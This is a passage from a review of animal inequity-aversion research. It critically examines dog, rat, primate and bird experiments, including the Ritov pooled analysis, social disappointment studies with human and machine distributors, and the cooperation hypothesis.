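Neither prediction held for the group as a whole. McGetrick and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of not being rewarded depended on what was in the partner's place, either in the main analysis (p = 0.66) or in the number of commands the dogs needed (p = 0.81). As far as they knew, this was the first paw-task study in which the full sample showed no response to inequity.

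They then picked out the ten dogs that earlier researchers would have called inequity-averse because they had given their paw fewer times beside a rewarded dog than beside an empty space. These ten gave up about as soon beside the box as beside a rewarded dog (p = 0.51), and significantly sooner than beside the empty space (p = 0.008). McGetrick and colleagues concluded that the old control had exaggerated the response to inequity.

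The second result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 20 dogs did better beside an empty space than beside a partner, which is roughly what chance would produce if the partner made no difference. Because a dog's persistence varies from one session to the next, choosing these ten tends to select dogs that happened to do unusually well beside the empty space. Almost any third condition would then look worse by comparison, with or without a box. The same selection should also have made the dogs' scores beside a partner look low compared with their scores beside the box. That difference was not significant, but a test of ten dogs could easily miss a moderate one.

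A pilot study provides cleaner support. A different experimenter tested 16 other dogs and again found no difference between a paid dog and a box. The pilot didn't include the empty space, so it can't show that waving food about raises a dog's hopes. It does suggest that a dog with a paid companion behaves much like a dog next to a container that somebody is filling with sausage. (The dogs could conceivably have regarded the box as a creature of some kind, but it barely moved and had no face.)

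The 2023 study matters because it identified a flaw in the main control and, even with that control in place, did not find the original effect. It does not establish the attainability explanation.

### Tests in which the food went somewhere

Two other studies help here because their controls also delivered food to the absent partner's place. In *What Are the Ingredients for an Inequity Paradigm?*, Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) tested whether dogs react to the human who treats them unequally, a question raised by the social disappointment hypothesis. They taught 44 pet dogs to press a buzzer for food, which arrived in bowls that slid into the dogs' enclosures. For 20 of the dogs, a visible experimenter gave the commands and pushed the bowls. For the other 24, people behind a curtain moved everything with sticks.

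The table gives the average number of times the dogs pressed the buzzer, out of a possible 30:

| Subject's reward | Partner's reward | Experimenter visible | Experimenter hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer food | Poorer food | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Poorer food | Better food | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| Nothing | Better food | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Nothing | (no partner) | 15.6 | 15.0 |

Without rewards, the dogs pressed about half as many times, whereas having a rewarded partner changed the count by about one press. When the experimenter was hidden, the unrewarded dogs pressed slightly more often with a partner present, perhaps because of social facilitation. Since the dogs didn't respond to inequity when they could see the experimenter, hiding her couldn't show whether any annoyance was directed at her.

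With the experimenter visible, the dogs showed more signs of stress when they went unrewarded beside a rewarded partner (about 0.8 per trial) than when they went unrewarded alone (0.4). Brucks and colleagues suggest that dogs may detect inequity but lack the self-control to stop working for food. That might explain why pet dogs accept bread when a partner gets sausage, but it is less convincing for the unrewarded conditions, where the dogs had no trouble stopping.

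In the paw task, both dogs' food had come from one bowl, so Brucks's group also wondered whether using separate bowls had removed an element of competition. McGetrick, Ausserwöger and colleagues (2019) ruled this out in *A Shared Food Source Is Not Necessary to Elicit Inequity Aversion*. They gave each dog its own bowl in the paw task, and the 22 dogs in their analysis still showed inequity aversion.

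How attainable the food seemed might also explain the difference between the two tasks. In the 2019 experiment, when the dog was alone, the experimenter waved food towards an empty space. In the buzzer test with pet dogs, a bowl of food slid into the empty enclosure next door, out of the subject's reach. The wolves and pack dogs had also pressed a buzzer, but a person handed them their food, and their control also involved moving food towards an absent partner. This pattern is what one would expect if the hand gesture produced the effect. However, the studies differed in several other ways, and the dogs in the 2023 study saw the same gesture but did not show the effect as a group.

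Katherine McAuliffe, who led the costly choice experiment with capuchins, used a task that needed no training. In *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs*, McAuliffe (2021) tested 72 dogs and 11 dingoes, Australian wild dogs closely related to domestic ones. An experimenter called the subject and a partner to two plates on either side of a transparent barrier. Both plates held food for the first 15 trials, and the subject's plate was empty for the next 15.

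On average, dogs approached on 14.8 of the 15 rewarded trials and 9.3 of the 15 unrewarded ones, while dingoes approached on 14.4 and 6.0 respectively, so food clearly mattered to both. But neither approached less often, or more slowly, when a partner was eating than in the four control conditions. In two of these controls, the experimenter put food on the absent partner's plate, much as McGetrick and colleagues later put it in a box. One group of dogs tended to approach more often in the inequity condition than when they had no partner for the whole session.

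McAuliffe wanted to know whether domestication produced inequity aversion in dogs, in which case dingoes should lack it. Since the dogs didn't show it either, the experiment couldn't test this idea. Eleven dingoes are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The result for dogs is more informative, but their partners were strangers. Range's dogs lived together, and a dog may care more about a housemate's treats than a stranger's.

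### What remains of the finding in dogs

McGetrick and colleagues still think there is evidence that dogs are inequity-averse, citing studies that don't rely on the empty space. In some of these, the control is a pair of dogs that both work without a reward. Range's original paper included such a test with 14 new dogs. They tended to give up sooner when only their partner was rewarded, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Teresa Romero and colleagues found a significant difference in 2019, also with 14 dogs (p = 0.015).

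This is a better control because the partner is present in both conditions. However, in Range's version the experimenter lifted a piece of food from the bowl each time the dog gave its paw, then put it back. That gesture could raise a dog's hopes, just as the wave towards an empty space could. A cleaner test would keep the partner there and have the experimenter put the food in a box.

The rest of the evidence comes from what the dogs did after the tests. In 2016, Brucks and colleagues let the pairs share a bowl of food after each session of the paw task. Dogs ate together for less time if only the partner had just been rewarded. They also spent less time near their partner and took longer to approach the experimenter. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a dog that has worked without reward might be hungrier or more irritable regardless of what its partner got. But the dogs also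 shared for less time after a session in which they got their usual food and their partner got something better. Their own reward was the same as under equity, so this is perhaps the best hint that dogs keep track of what a companion receives. In the 2017 buzzer experiment, the previous session had no detectable effect on sharing.

Horowitz instead let dogs choose between people. Each of her 38 subjects visited two trainers together with a second dog, and both trainers told the dogs to sit. The fair trainer gave each dog one treat. The unfair trainer gave the subject one treat and gave the other dog three in one test and none in the other. After two visits to each trainer, the second dog left and the subject could walk up to either trainer, both now holding empty plates.

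Of the 32 dogs that made a valid choice in the first test, 25 went to the trainer who had given the other dog more. In the second test, 16 chose the fair trainer and 17 the unfair one. So the dogs showed no aversion to either kind of inequity. Horowitz thinks they preferred the over-rewarding trainer in the first test because she had handed out eight treats in all, compared with the fair trainer's four, and so seemed the better prospect.

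This explanation is sensible, though incomplete. In the second test the fair trainer had handed out twice as much food as the unfair one, yet the dogs didn't favour her. Horowitz suggests that the dogs may have found three treats at once hard to ignore. *Inequity aversion in dogs* also points out that the companion had left by the time the subject chose, so the comparison between them may no longer have mattered. The experiment therefore shows that any resentment is too weak to put dogs off a generous stranger, but it leaves open whether they mind unequal treatment while it is happening.

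Dogs that stop working when someone stops rewarding them could still avoid being exploited. McGetrick and colleagues distinguish true inequity aversion, which requires an animal to compare its reward with a partner's, from functional inequity aversion, in which it avoids bad deals by other means. A wolf that stops joining hunts that bring it no food would be protected against greedy partners without noticing how much they ate. On the four-rung ladder of fairness, this would be a learned policy, not a preference based on comparison.

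### Rats in a double maze

In an experiment published in 2016, Lina Oberliessen and her colleagues in Düsseldorf let rats control how food was divided. Her doctoral thesis, *Inequity aversion in social species* (Oberließen, 2019), describes the experiment in full. The apparatus was two T-shaped mazes facing each other. One rat, the actor, chose between a left and a right compartment, and the experimenters then guided its partner into the compartment opposite. A transparent wall with holes let the two rats see, hear and smell each other.

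The actor got one sugar pellet whichever side it chose. The partner got one pellet on one side and three on the other. The sides switched places irregularly between sessions, so each session began with eight trials, each allowing entry to only one compartment, to let the actor learn what each side delivered. The actor then made 20 free choices. Every actor did 12 sessions with a live partner and 12 with a toy rat that received pellets in the same way.

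The 19 actor rats chose the equal side 51.9% of the time with a live partner and 45.6% of the time with the toy. The difference was statistically significant but was little more than one choice in a session of 20. The rats' choices did not differ significantly from chance with a live partner, but with the toy they favoured the side where three pellets dropped.

As in Fletcher's drawer test with capuchins, an actor with any Fehr–Schmidt aversion to getting less than its partner should always take the equal side, but the rats as a group were close to indifferent. The main finding was that the rats' preference for the side with more pellets disappeared when another rat was there to eat them.

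Oberließen attributes the preference in the toy condition to the sound or smell of the pellets, which rats had learned to associate with eating. She argues that this can't explain a preference for equality with a live partner, since the pellets sounded the same, but the rats as a group showed no such preference. The unequal side may just have been less attractive with a live partner, which ate its pellets quickly, than with the toy, whose pellets stayed where they fell. A better control might remove the toy's pellets as fast as a rat would eat them.

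Oberließen also looked at the rats individually, because their choices varied widely. She classed nine of the 19 as inequity-averse because their choices with the partner and with the toy differed by an amount that would rarely arise if the sessions were shuffled at random. These nine chose the equal side 56.2% of the time with a partner and 42.0% with the toy. The other ten chose it about 48% of the time in both cases. Nine is more than expected by chance, so some rats probably did respond to the partner. Comparing the two groups afterwards adds little, since she had defined them by the difference between partner and toy.

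The response was stronger in dominant rats. Before the experiment, the researchers paired cage-mates and classed a rat as dominant if it consistently sniffed and explored the other more than the other did in return. In relative terms, the five dominant actors chose the equal side about 30% more often with a partner than with the toy. The 14 subordinates chose it 9% more often, a difference that could have been chance. The partners came from other cages, so the dominant rats weren't responding to a cage-mate they already dominated.

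Five animals are too few for a reliable comparison, but the direction of the difference is interesting. Dominant rats usually get to scarce food first, and Oberließen speculates that denying others an advantage could help them keep their rank. A rat with that motive would be defending a privilege, and it might be happy with an unequal division in its own favour.

### Equal shares or more food for others

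Researchers have also tested how rats respond to divisions in their own favour. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues used a similar maze in experiments published from 2015 onwards. The actor could choose food for itself alone, or the same amount plus food for a partner, and tended to choose food for both. Cristina Márquez and colleagues also studied rats' choices about feeding a partner in 2015. Oberliessen and Kalenscher count both sets of results as advantageous inequity aversion, but note that other researchers call the same behaviour prosociality, or a preference for mutual reward.

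The choice between these names matters. A rat that dislikes being ahead will feed its partner, but so will a rat that likes others to be fed or simply enjoys company at a meal. To tell them apart, one has to combine this choice with the one in Oberliessen's experiment. In both cases the actor gets one pellet for itself, and the table shows how many the partner would get from actors with different motives:

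| What the actor wants | Choice between 0 and 1 for the partner | Choice between 1 and 3 for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 |
| The partner to eat more | 1 | 3 |
| The partner to eat less | 0 | 1 |

Only an actor that wants equal shares will give the partner one pellet in both tests. The published results lean slightly that way, since rats preferred to feed their partner when the alternative was nothing, and were less drawn to the three-pellet side when a partner was there. But the experiments used different rats, and a mix of generous and competitive animals could produce both averages even if no rat cared about equality. Oberliessen and Kalenscher recommend testing the same individuals for both kinds of inequity aversion, which would settle the question.

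Other findings from these experiments don't specifically support fairness as the explanation. Márquez's rats were sensitive to their partner's attempts to get food, which looks more like a response to another animal's wants than to a gap between two rewards. Hernandez-Lallement's group found that damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, abolished the preference for feeding both rats. This suggests that the preference depends on emotional or social processing, but a rat would presumably need such processing whether it enjoyed seeing others fed or disliked inequality. The actor also lost nothing by feeding its partner, so even a very slight liking for seeing the partner fed would have been enough to produce the preference.

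### Three species, three different responses

Reviews list capuchins, dogs and rats side by side as species with evidence of disadvantageous inequity aversion. The animals in the best-known experiments did quite different things:

| | What the animal does | Its own reward when treated unequally | The response | Food it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin | Trades a token | Poorer food | Refuses to trade or eat | The poorer food |
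| Dog | Gives a paw | Nothing | Stops sooner than when alone | None |
| Rat | Enters one of two compartments | The same as always | Chooses equality slightly more often than with a toy | None |

A capuchin that throws away cucumber loses food, whereas a dog that stops giving its paw when it gets no reward loses no food and saves some effort. The dog keeps working if it gets bread while its partner gets sausage, which is the closest equivalent to the capuchin's situation. Instead of protesting, the rat decides what its partner will get, a choice that neither the capuchin nor the dog has.

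The likely alternative explanations also differ between species. A capuchin may be frustrated at seeing a grape it can't have, a dog may have stopped expecting a reward, and a rat may be responding to the sight and sound of uneaten pellets. Ruling out one of these explanations in one species doesn't rule out the others. Positive results from three species are therefore weaker evidence than three demonstrations of the same behaviour would be.

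One remedy would be to give different species the same test. Oberließen and Range tried this in part by training wolves and dogs to choose between equal and unequal divisions on a touchscreen. The animals showed no preference for equal divisions. But during training they had come to prefer the symbol for the unequal one, and they apparently kept choosing it without understanding that their choices now affected a partner.

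## Pooled data and new tests, 2017 to 2026

In most of the token experiments, a person has both good and poor food available and gives the subject the poor food. An animal could object to that person's behaviour without caring what its neighbour gets. Hiding the experimenter from dogs hadn't settled whether animals were doing this, but an experiment with chimpanzees gave a clearer result.

### Human and machine distributors

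Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* that chimpanzees compare how a person treats them with how that person could have treated them. They called the resulting reaction social disappointment. A chimpanzee that gets carrot from someone who also has grapes may resent the person for not giving it a grape, even if it doesn't keep track of what other chimpanzees receive.

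Nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo took part. On each trial the subject pulled a tool out of an apparatus and saw the poorer of two pieces of food land on a table and the better one disappear into a trap. Putting the tool back opened a window to the food on the table. For some of the chimpanzees an experimenter placed the food, and for the others a machine tipped it into position with nobody else in the room. Every chimpanzee did half its sessions beside a partner that got the better food. In the other half the compartment next door was empty, but the better food still arrived there. The main explanations predict different results:

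| Explanation | Human or machine | Partner or no partner |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | No difference | More refusals with a partner |
| Disappointment about the food | No difference | No difference |
| Social disappointment | More refusals with a human | No difference |

The chimpanzees refused food in 26.1% of trials when the human served it and 2.4% when the machine did. The presence of a partner made no significant difference when the machine served the food (p = 0.84). When the human served it, the chimpanzees refused significantly more often without a partner, the opposite of what inequity aversion predicts. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that watching another chimpanzee eat triggers competition over food, making it harder to refuse.

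The chimpanzees might instead have refused so that the human would give them something better. Engelmann and colleagues think this unlikely because the animals rarely begged and threw the tool out of the room in only 1.6% of trials. Mostly they dropped it or took it to a corner. This looks more like sulking than bargaining, although refusing to cooperate can also be a way to bargain.

The comparison between human and machine is weaker than the percentages suggest. Each chimpanzee encountered only one of them, so the comparison is between two groups of four or five animals, and a couple of stubborn individuals could account for much of the gap. The experiment also had no condition in which both animals got the poorer food, so it can't show how often these chimpanzees would refuse if a human treated them equally. The comparison between partner and no partner is stronger because every chimpanzee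 experienced both, and it is the one that counts against inequity aversion.

*Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with 12 monkeys that pulled a lever for food. In a typical session with a human, a monkey refused 16.7% of the food beside a partner and 25% when alone. With a machine, the figures were 0% and 4.2%. The monkeys refused significantly more food with the human than with the machine (p = 0.003), in a model that assumed this difference was the same with and without a partner. There was weak evidence that the difference depended on whether a partner was present (p = 0.075), so the researchers advise caution.

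They also added the equal condition that the chimpanzee experiment lacked. Social disappointment predicts that monkeys should still refuse poor food from a human when the partner gets poor food too, because they can see the better food and the human could have given it to them. But refusals almost disappeared, and their rate no longer differed between the human and the machine (p = 0.98). Titchener and colleagues point out that the experimenter never reached for the better food, so the monkeys may not have expected any. The equal sessions also came last, when the monkeys may have grown used to the poorer food. Inequity aversion would explain why refusals were rare under equal treatment, but not why the monkeys had refused at least as often when the better food went to an empty compartment as when it went to a partner.

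If social disappointment is right, it should matter whether the person had a choice. According to Scimex's *Chimpanzees can be forgiving when wronged if they know it was unintentional*, chimpanzees reacted less negatively to poorer food when they could see that the experimenter was physically unable to reach the better food. Whether the experimenter seemed to know where the better food was made no difference, so the headline overstates the results. The first finding supports social disappointment because the food was the same and only the experimenter's options changed. However, the obstacle might also have convinced the chimpanzees that they weren't going to get the better food, which would be similar to the attainability explanation for dogs.

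### Pooling 23 studies

Most of these experiments are too small to settle much on their own. Ritov and colleagues asked for the original data from 30 eligible studies and received them for 23. The data covered 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including apes, monkeys, parrots and crows. All the studies used accept/reject tasks with two animals, and 20 of the 23 involved trading tokens. The analysis left out trials in which the subject got food without working for it, because defenders of inequity aversion consider a task essential.

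Schweinfurth and Call had simply counted positive and negative results. Ritov's group instead estimated how much a condition changes the chance of a refusal. If p is the probability that an animal refuses on a given trial, their model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β · x

where x is 1 in the condition of interest and 0 otherwise, a sets the ordinary rate of refusal, and β is the effect of the condition. Both a and β can vary between species, studies and individual animals. This prevents a few monkeys with hundreds of trials each from counting as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence.

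Ritov and colleagues made three comparisons. For inequity, they compared trials in which a partner got better food, or the same food for less work, with all other trials. For disappointment, they compared trials in which the experimenter handled better food, or a partner ate it, with trials in which neither happened. To separate the two, they looked only at trials with better food and tested whether animals refused more often when a partner was treated better. This last comparison used 17 studies and 244 animals.

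The coefficients are easier to interpret as refusal rates. An animal that refuses 10% of the time has odds of refusing of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A coefficient of 0.257 multiplies those odds by e^0.257, or 1.29, which gives 0.144 and a refusal rate of 12.6%. The last column of the table does the same for each estimate and its 95% interval:

| Comparison | β (95% interval) | p | Refusal rate, from a baseline of 10% |
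|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 0.09 | 12.6% (9.7 to 16.1%) |
| Disappointment | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 0.03 | 15.7% (11.0 to 22.4%) |
| Inequity beyond disappointment | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0.99 | 10.0% (7.0 to 13.6%) |

The disappointment result cannot, on its own, distinguish disappointment from inequity aversion. Every trial in which a partner received better food also counted as one that featured better food, so animals that cared only about inequity would have produced a positive coefficient here too. The bottom row favours disappointment because, on average, animals refused no more often when a partner received the better food than when the food merely appeared.

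Ritov and colleagues registered only the inequity comparison before collecting the data. They added the other two comparisons later as exploratory analyses, so a p-value of 0.03 for disappointment is only suggestive. They also can't tell whether the animals were disappointed in the food or in the person, because only two of the studies, the chimpanzee and macaque experiments described above, compared human and machine distributors.

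### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of none

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the data are too imprecise to detect one. Evidence of no effect requires an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. Suppose the smallest effect that matters is an increase in refusals from 10% to 15%. For all the species together, the interval for inequity beyond disappointment has an upper limit of 13.6%, so the data count against an average increase to 15%.

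The pooled data are much less informative about any one species. The same comparison for capuchins rests on 30 animals in three studies, and its interval runs from −0.156 to 0.830, or from 8.7% to 20.3% in refusal rates. Talbot and colleagues had found that refusals rose from about 10% to 19% when a partner got a better reward. That corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.75, which falls inside the interval, so the pooled analysis is consistent with their result.

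The simpler inequity comparison used 43 capuchins and gave a coefficient of 0.375 (−0.294 to 0.979). This range is also compatible with anything from a slight fall in refusals to more than a doubling, but it is hard to reconcile with the jump from 5% to 40% in the 2003 experiment, which would need a coefficient of about 2.5. For the 81 chimpanzees, the estimate was −0.075 (−0.640 to 0.514). If capuchins do respond to inequity in these tasks, their typical response is far weaker than the one in the 2003 experiment.

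The paper's title reports only a lack of evidence for inequity aversion, but in the discussion Ritov and colleagues suggest that non-human animals don't have the disadvantageous kind. That is a fair reading of the average across species, but too strong for capuchins or chimpanzees taken separately. Ritov was more careful in Neuroscience News' *Do Animals Really Understand Fairness?*, where he allowed for a very weak effect that might appear only in particular settings.

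An average could also hide a strong response in one species. The researchers tried to account for this by analysing only species with reported inequity aversion, and again found no significant effect (0.200, interval −0.185 to 0.571). They accept that one of those species could still be an exception, but argue that a few scattered exceptions would provide little support for the cooperation hypothesis.

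Seven eligible studies are missing because their data weren't available, but only one of them reported a positive result, so including them probably wouldn't have produced an overall effect. The studies excluded by design matter more. The analysis contains no dog studies, because those usually count how many commands a dog obeys, and no rat studies, because the rats chose between ways of dividing rewards. It also leaves out group tests and tasks in which animals cooperate for food. The dog experiments had often found a response to inequity, and *Inequity aversion in dogs* argued in 2018 that they had ruled out every alternative explanation. The later experiment with the cardboard box makes that claim hard to maintain, but the pooled analysis provides no evidence for or against it.

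The comparison between inequity and disappointment may also be flawed because it mixes two kinds of control trial. In some, as in 2003, the better food went to an empty compartment. In others, as in Talbot's experiment, both animals saw the better food but got the poorer kind. If animals refuse more often when alone, as the chimpanzees did with a human in 2017, the empty-compartment trials overstate how often animals refuse from disappointment and could hide a real response to inequity. As typical examples, Ritov and colleagues cite four studies with an empty compartment and seven in which both animals got the poorer food, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result. It would still be worth repeating the comparison using only control trials with a partner present.

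### Bonobos

The first new evidence after the pooled analysis, which had included only five bonobos, came from a study of that species. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. They first repeated a 2009 experiment by Juliane Bräuer and colleagues, in which apes traded a plastic tube for food. The subject always got carrot or apple, and its partner got either the same food or a grape. Both kinds of food were always in view.

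The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, but they did so significantly more often when the partner got grapes (p = 0.008). The researchers then added the bonobo data from 2009, which brought the total to nine animals and 2,027 trials. In the combined data, the odds of a completed trade were 3.25 times as high under equity as under inequity. If the bonobos refused 10% of trades under equity, they would refuse about 27% under inequity, a much larger effect than the average in the pooled analysis.

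Ritov's table counts the 2009 experiment as a negative result because Bräuer's group analysed bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans together and found no inequity aversion. When Radovanović's group analysed the bonobos separately, the effect was highly significant. They had reason to do so because bonobos had refused most often, but picking out the most responsive of several species tends to exaggerate its response. The new data are better evidence because they came from new trials, though two of the bonobos took part in both experiments.

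The statistics probably still overstate the certainty of the result. The main model allowed for differences in how often each bonobo refused overall, but not in how strongly inequity affected each one. As a check, the researchers left out one pair at a time. But there were 46 pairings among nine animals, so each bonobo stayed in the data through its other pairings, and the check can't show whether one or two individuals were responsible for the effect. The paper describes the check's outcome as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption.

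This experiment couldn't rule out disappointment either. The experimenter picked up a grape only when the partner was going to get one, so the bonobos might have been reacting to seeing someone handle it. Radovanović and colleagues therefore repeated the 2017 chimpanzee experiment, assigning three of the bonobos to the machine and three to the human.

The bonobos refused significantly more often when the machine gave a partner the better food than in any of the other three conditions. Social disappointment can't explain this, because no human was in the room. Inequity aversion can, but it also predicts more refusals when a human feeds the partner, which didn't happen. This is especially puzzling because a human handed out the food in the token experiment, where a partner's grapes did make a difference. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation, but suggest that bonobos may be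 more docile than chimpanzees when a person decides what they get. They cautiously count both experiments as support for inequity aversion.

Bonobos and chimpanzees gave nearly opposite results in the same task. Chimpanzees refused most with a human distributor and no partner, while bonobos refused most with a machine distributor and a partner. This could be a real difference between the species, but six bonobos and nine chimpanzees, divided between the two kinds of distributor, are too few to distinguish it from differences between individuals. The bonobo experiments are so far rather weak evidence that bonobos are averse to inequity, but they are a good reason to test more bonobos.

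### Tests in groups

Testing animals in pairs makes an experiment easier to control, but apes and monkeys normally find and eat food with several others around. In *Chimpanzees' responses to disadvantageous inequity in a group context*, Martínez, Hall and colleagues (2026) let all members of a group trade tokens whenever they liked. The 27 chimpanzees reacted negatively to getting low-value food when others got better food. They rarely rejected medium- or high-value food, which may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

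Talbot's capuchins had shown the same pattern. This pattern doesn't help separate inequity aversion from disappointment, because a chimpanzee that had hoped for a grape would also find poor food easiest to reject.

The chimpanzees reacted more strongly to inequity when individuals with whom they had close bonds were present. If they were concerned only with the food and the experimenter, the presence of these individuals should not affect their reactions. Martínez and colleagues suggest that reacting to inequity may help to keep relationships equitable. The bonobos showed the opposite pattern, as they were more tolerant of a partner who received a better reward if the two often groomed each other. Radovanović and colleagues estimated that their data gave them only a 28% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the bonobo result may not hold up. Either pattern is also easy to explain,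 because friends may care more about fair treatment or may be less inclined to track who gets more.

Martínez and Brosnan (2025) ran a similar test with capuchins in *Capuchin monkeys' responses to inequity in a group context*. Katerina Petrova (2026) writes in *Monkeys ignored isolated cases of unfairness*, an article in the Russian science magazine N+1, that capuchins in a group can also refuse food when rewards are unequal, but very rarely do.

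### Occasional inequity

In nearly all the earlier experiments, the partner did better on every trial of an unequal session. Among animals that live together, one is more likely to do better only some of the time. Simmons, Hopper and colleagues, including Brosnan, examined this in *Inconsistently inequitable outcomes do not lead to negative responses in non-human primates* (2026). They proposed that an animal should tolerate some inequity, because giving up a partner who is usually fair would be wasteful.

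According to Petrova, Simmons and colleagues tested chimpanzees, capuchins, squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys with tokens, and the partner got the better food in either 25% or 50% of trials. None of the four kinds of primate showed inequity aversion at either level. The chimpanzees and capuchins had responded to inequity in earlier experiments by Brosnan and her colleagues, but the squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys had not. Simmons and colleagues concluded that primates may tolerate inequity if it is infrequent enough.

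That is possible, but the result is also what one would expect if the animals didn't care about inequity at all. The earlier positive results show only that some of these animals had once refused more when inequity was constant. To demonstrate a threshold, the researchers would have to vary the proportion of unequal trials up to 100% within a single experiment and show that refusals increase at some point. A small effect would also be harder to detect at 25% because there are fewer unequal trials.

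The animals refused more often when alone than with a partner. Simmons and colleagues suggest that a lone animal focuses more on its disappointing food, or that company makes the disappointment easier to bear. The chimpanzees with a human distributor had shown the same pattern in 2017, and the macaques had tended toward it. If company generally makes animals more willing to accept poor food, comparing animals tested alone with animals whose partner gets better food will tend to hide inequity aversion. This strengthens the case for controls in which a partner is present but gets no better food.

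### Whether refusing food is a good measure

Simmons and colleagues also offer an explanation that would apply to the pooled analysis. Primates seldom refuse food, so an animal might notice that it was getting less than its partner, dislike the difference and eat the food anyway. Counting refusals would then miss most of the animal's response to inequity. This concern is reasonable, especially since an animal that refuses food goes without it.

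But refusals can reveal some reactions. In the pooled data, they increased when better food appeared, so at least some animals were willing to turn down food when disappointed. Ritov and colleagues also cite studies of people in equivalent procedures, where a partner's better reward had an effect beyond that of disappointment. An inequity response as strong as the human one should therefore have been visible in animals, though a weaker one might not have been.

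In the Leipzig experiments, the apes could also reject the distributor's offer without going hungry, by putting the tool into a second apparatus that gave the same poorer food. If the prospect of losing food had been keeping them from refusing, they might have used this option more when a partner was doing better. Neither the chimpanzees nor the bonobos did so to a significant extent, though an ape may see little point in walking over to another apparatus for the same food.

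Researchers can also look at behaviour other than refusal. In one experiment in *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, monkeys cooperated to obtain food and then received equal or unequal amounts. They were more likely to show aggression and signs of stress after getting less than their partner than after an equal division. Getting more than the partner had no such effect. This approach is promising because the monkeys could show displeasure without giving up any food. However, the larger reward was in view before the division, so the researchers couldn't completely rule out that the monkeys had simply expected to get it.

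Petrova mentions two other kinds of protest. Guinea baboons refuse to cooperate with selfish partners, and chimpanzees punish those that steal food others have worked to obtain. These situations are much closer to the ones in which a sense of fairness would be useful. But neither reaction requires the animal to compare rewards. The baboons may just be avoiding a bad deal, and a chimpanzee can be angry about losing its own food.

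Refusals may be an insensitive measure of inequity aversion, which would weaken the negative results without weakening the positive ones. But refusals also seem to depend on who hands out the food, whether the animal is alone and how much it likes what it is offered. They can therefore produce false positives as well as false negatives, which weakens the older evidence for inequity aversion too.

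Ritov and Engelmann have since developed the idea that animals expect certain treatment from particular individuals. Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) propose in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups* that these expectations came first and evolved into expectations of fairness among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct close relatives. On this view, a chimpanzee can feel mistreated by someone without comparing its reward with another chimpanzee's. The idea is consistent with chimpanzees refusing food from a human and accepting it from a machine, but not with bonobos refusing most when a machine fed their partner.

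## Whether animal fairness is conserved or convergent

By about 2010, the species that refused unequal rewards seemed to be those that often cooperate with unrelated animals. Capuchins and chimpanzees had refused in at least some laboratories, while orangutans and squirrel monkeys, which rarely cooperate in this way, had not. A pattern like this can help show where a behaviour comes from, even if the result for each species is uncertain.

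### Four explanations and their predictions

Monkeys and apes may have inherited inequity aversion from a common ancestor, or it may have evolved separately in species that cooperate. Animals may also have no special response to inequity and simply judge a reward against what they expected. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana, then secretly swapped it for lettuce. The monkeys normally ate lettuce, but after the swap they often left it. Seeing a partner get a grape might raise a monkey's expectations in the same way. Animals might also learn the response during their lives, for example because protesting has got them more food.

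| Explanation | Which animals should respond | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from a common ancestor | Whole branches of the family tree, whatever their way of life | Close relatives that differ |
| Separate evolution in cooperative species | Scattered species that cooperate with non-relatives | Cooperative species that don't respond, or solitary ones that do |
| Reward judged against expectation | Almost any animal that learns from rewards, with or without a partner | Refusals that occur only when a partner gets the better food |
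| Learning within a lifetime | Some individuals and groups within a species | The same response after very different upbringings |

These explanations can overlap. The habit of judging rewards against expectations is probably very old, so animals could have inherited that habit and nothing more specific.

### The cooperation hypothesis

Brosnan set out the cooperation hypothesis in 2011. Suppose two unrelated animals hunt together and one keeps taking most of the meat. The other would do better with a partner that shares more evenly, and it is more likely to leave if it dislikes getting less. If its present partner is greedier than average, even a replacement picked at random will probably be an improvement. Animals that dislike getting less therefore end up in better partnerships and have more offspring.

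The hypothesis applies only if animals can change partners, so it predicts no response to inequity in solitary species, in species that live in groups without cooperating much, or in species where an animal would lose too much by leaving a partner.

The argument has a gap, because cooperation could survive without animals comparing rewards. Functional inequity aversion, which involves no comparison, would also get an animal away from a greedy partner. Comparison would still be useful, since seeing the partner's share would help the animal tell whether a small meal was due to greed or a poor hunt. Brosnan and de Waal also point out that natural selection favours animals that do better than their competitors, not just those that do well.

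### How the species line up

| Species | Cooperation | Reported response to a partner's better reward |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchin, chimpanzee | Extensive, including with non-relatives | In some laboratories |
| Dog, wolf | Group hunting (wolves) | Mainly when the subject gets nothing |
| Carrion crow, raven | Some | Yes, but stronger with no partner present |
| Rat | Some, in experiments | Slight, in a choice task |
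| Orangutan | Little in the wild | No |
| Squirrel monkey | Little | Not in pairs, but yes in groups |
| Owl monkey | Mainly between mates | No |
| Kea | None confirmed in the wild | No |
| Marmoset | Extensive, in raising young | Mostly no |
| Cleaner fish | Extensive | No |

The top and middle of the table seem to fit the hypothesis fairly well, but wolves are a doubtful case. A wild pack is usually a pair of parents with their offspring, so most of its cooperation is between relatives. The evidence from birds is also unclear. Wascher and Bugnyar (2013), in *Behavioral Responses to Inequity in Reward Distribution and Working Effort*, tested carrion crows and ravens, which traded less often when a partner got better food. They traded even less when they saw the better food with no partner there, which suggests that they were reacting to the food itself.

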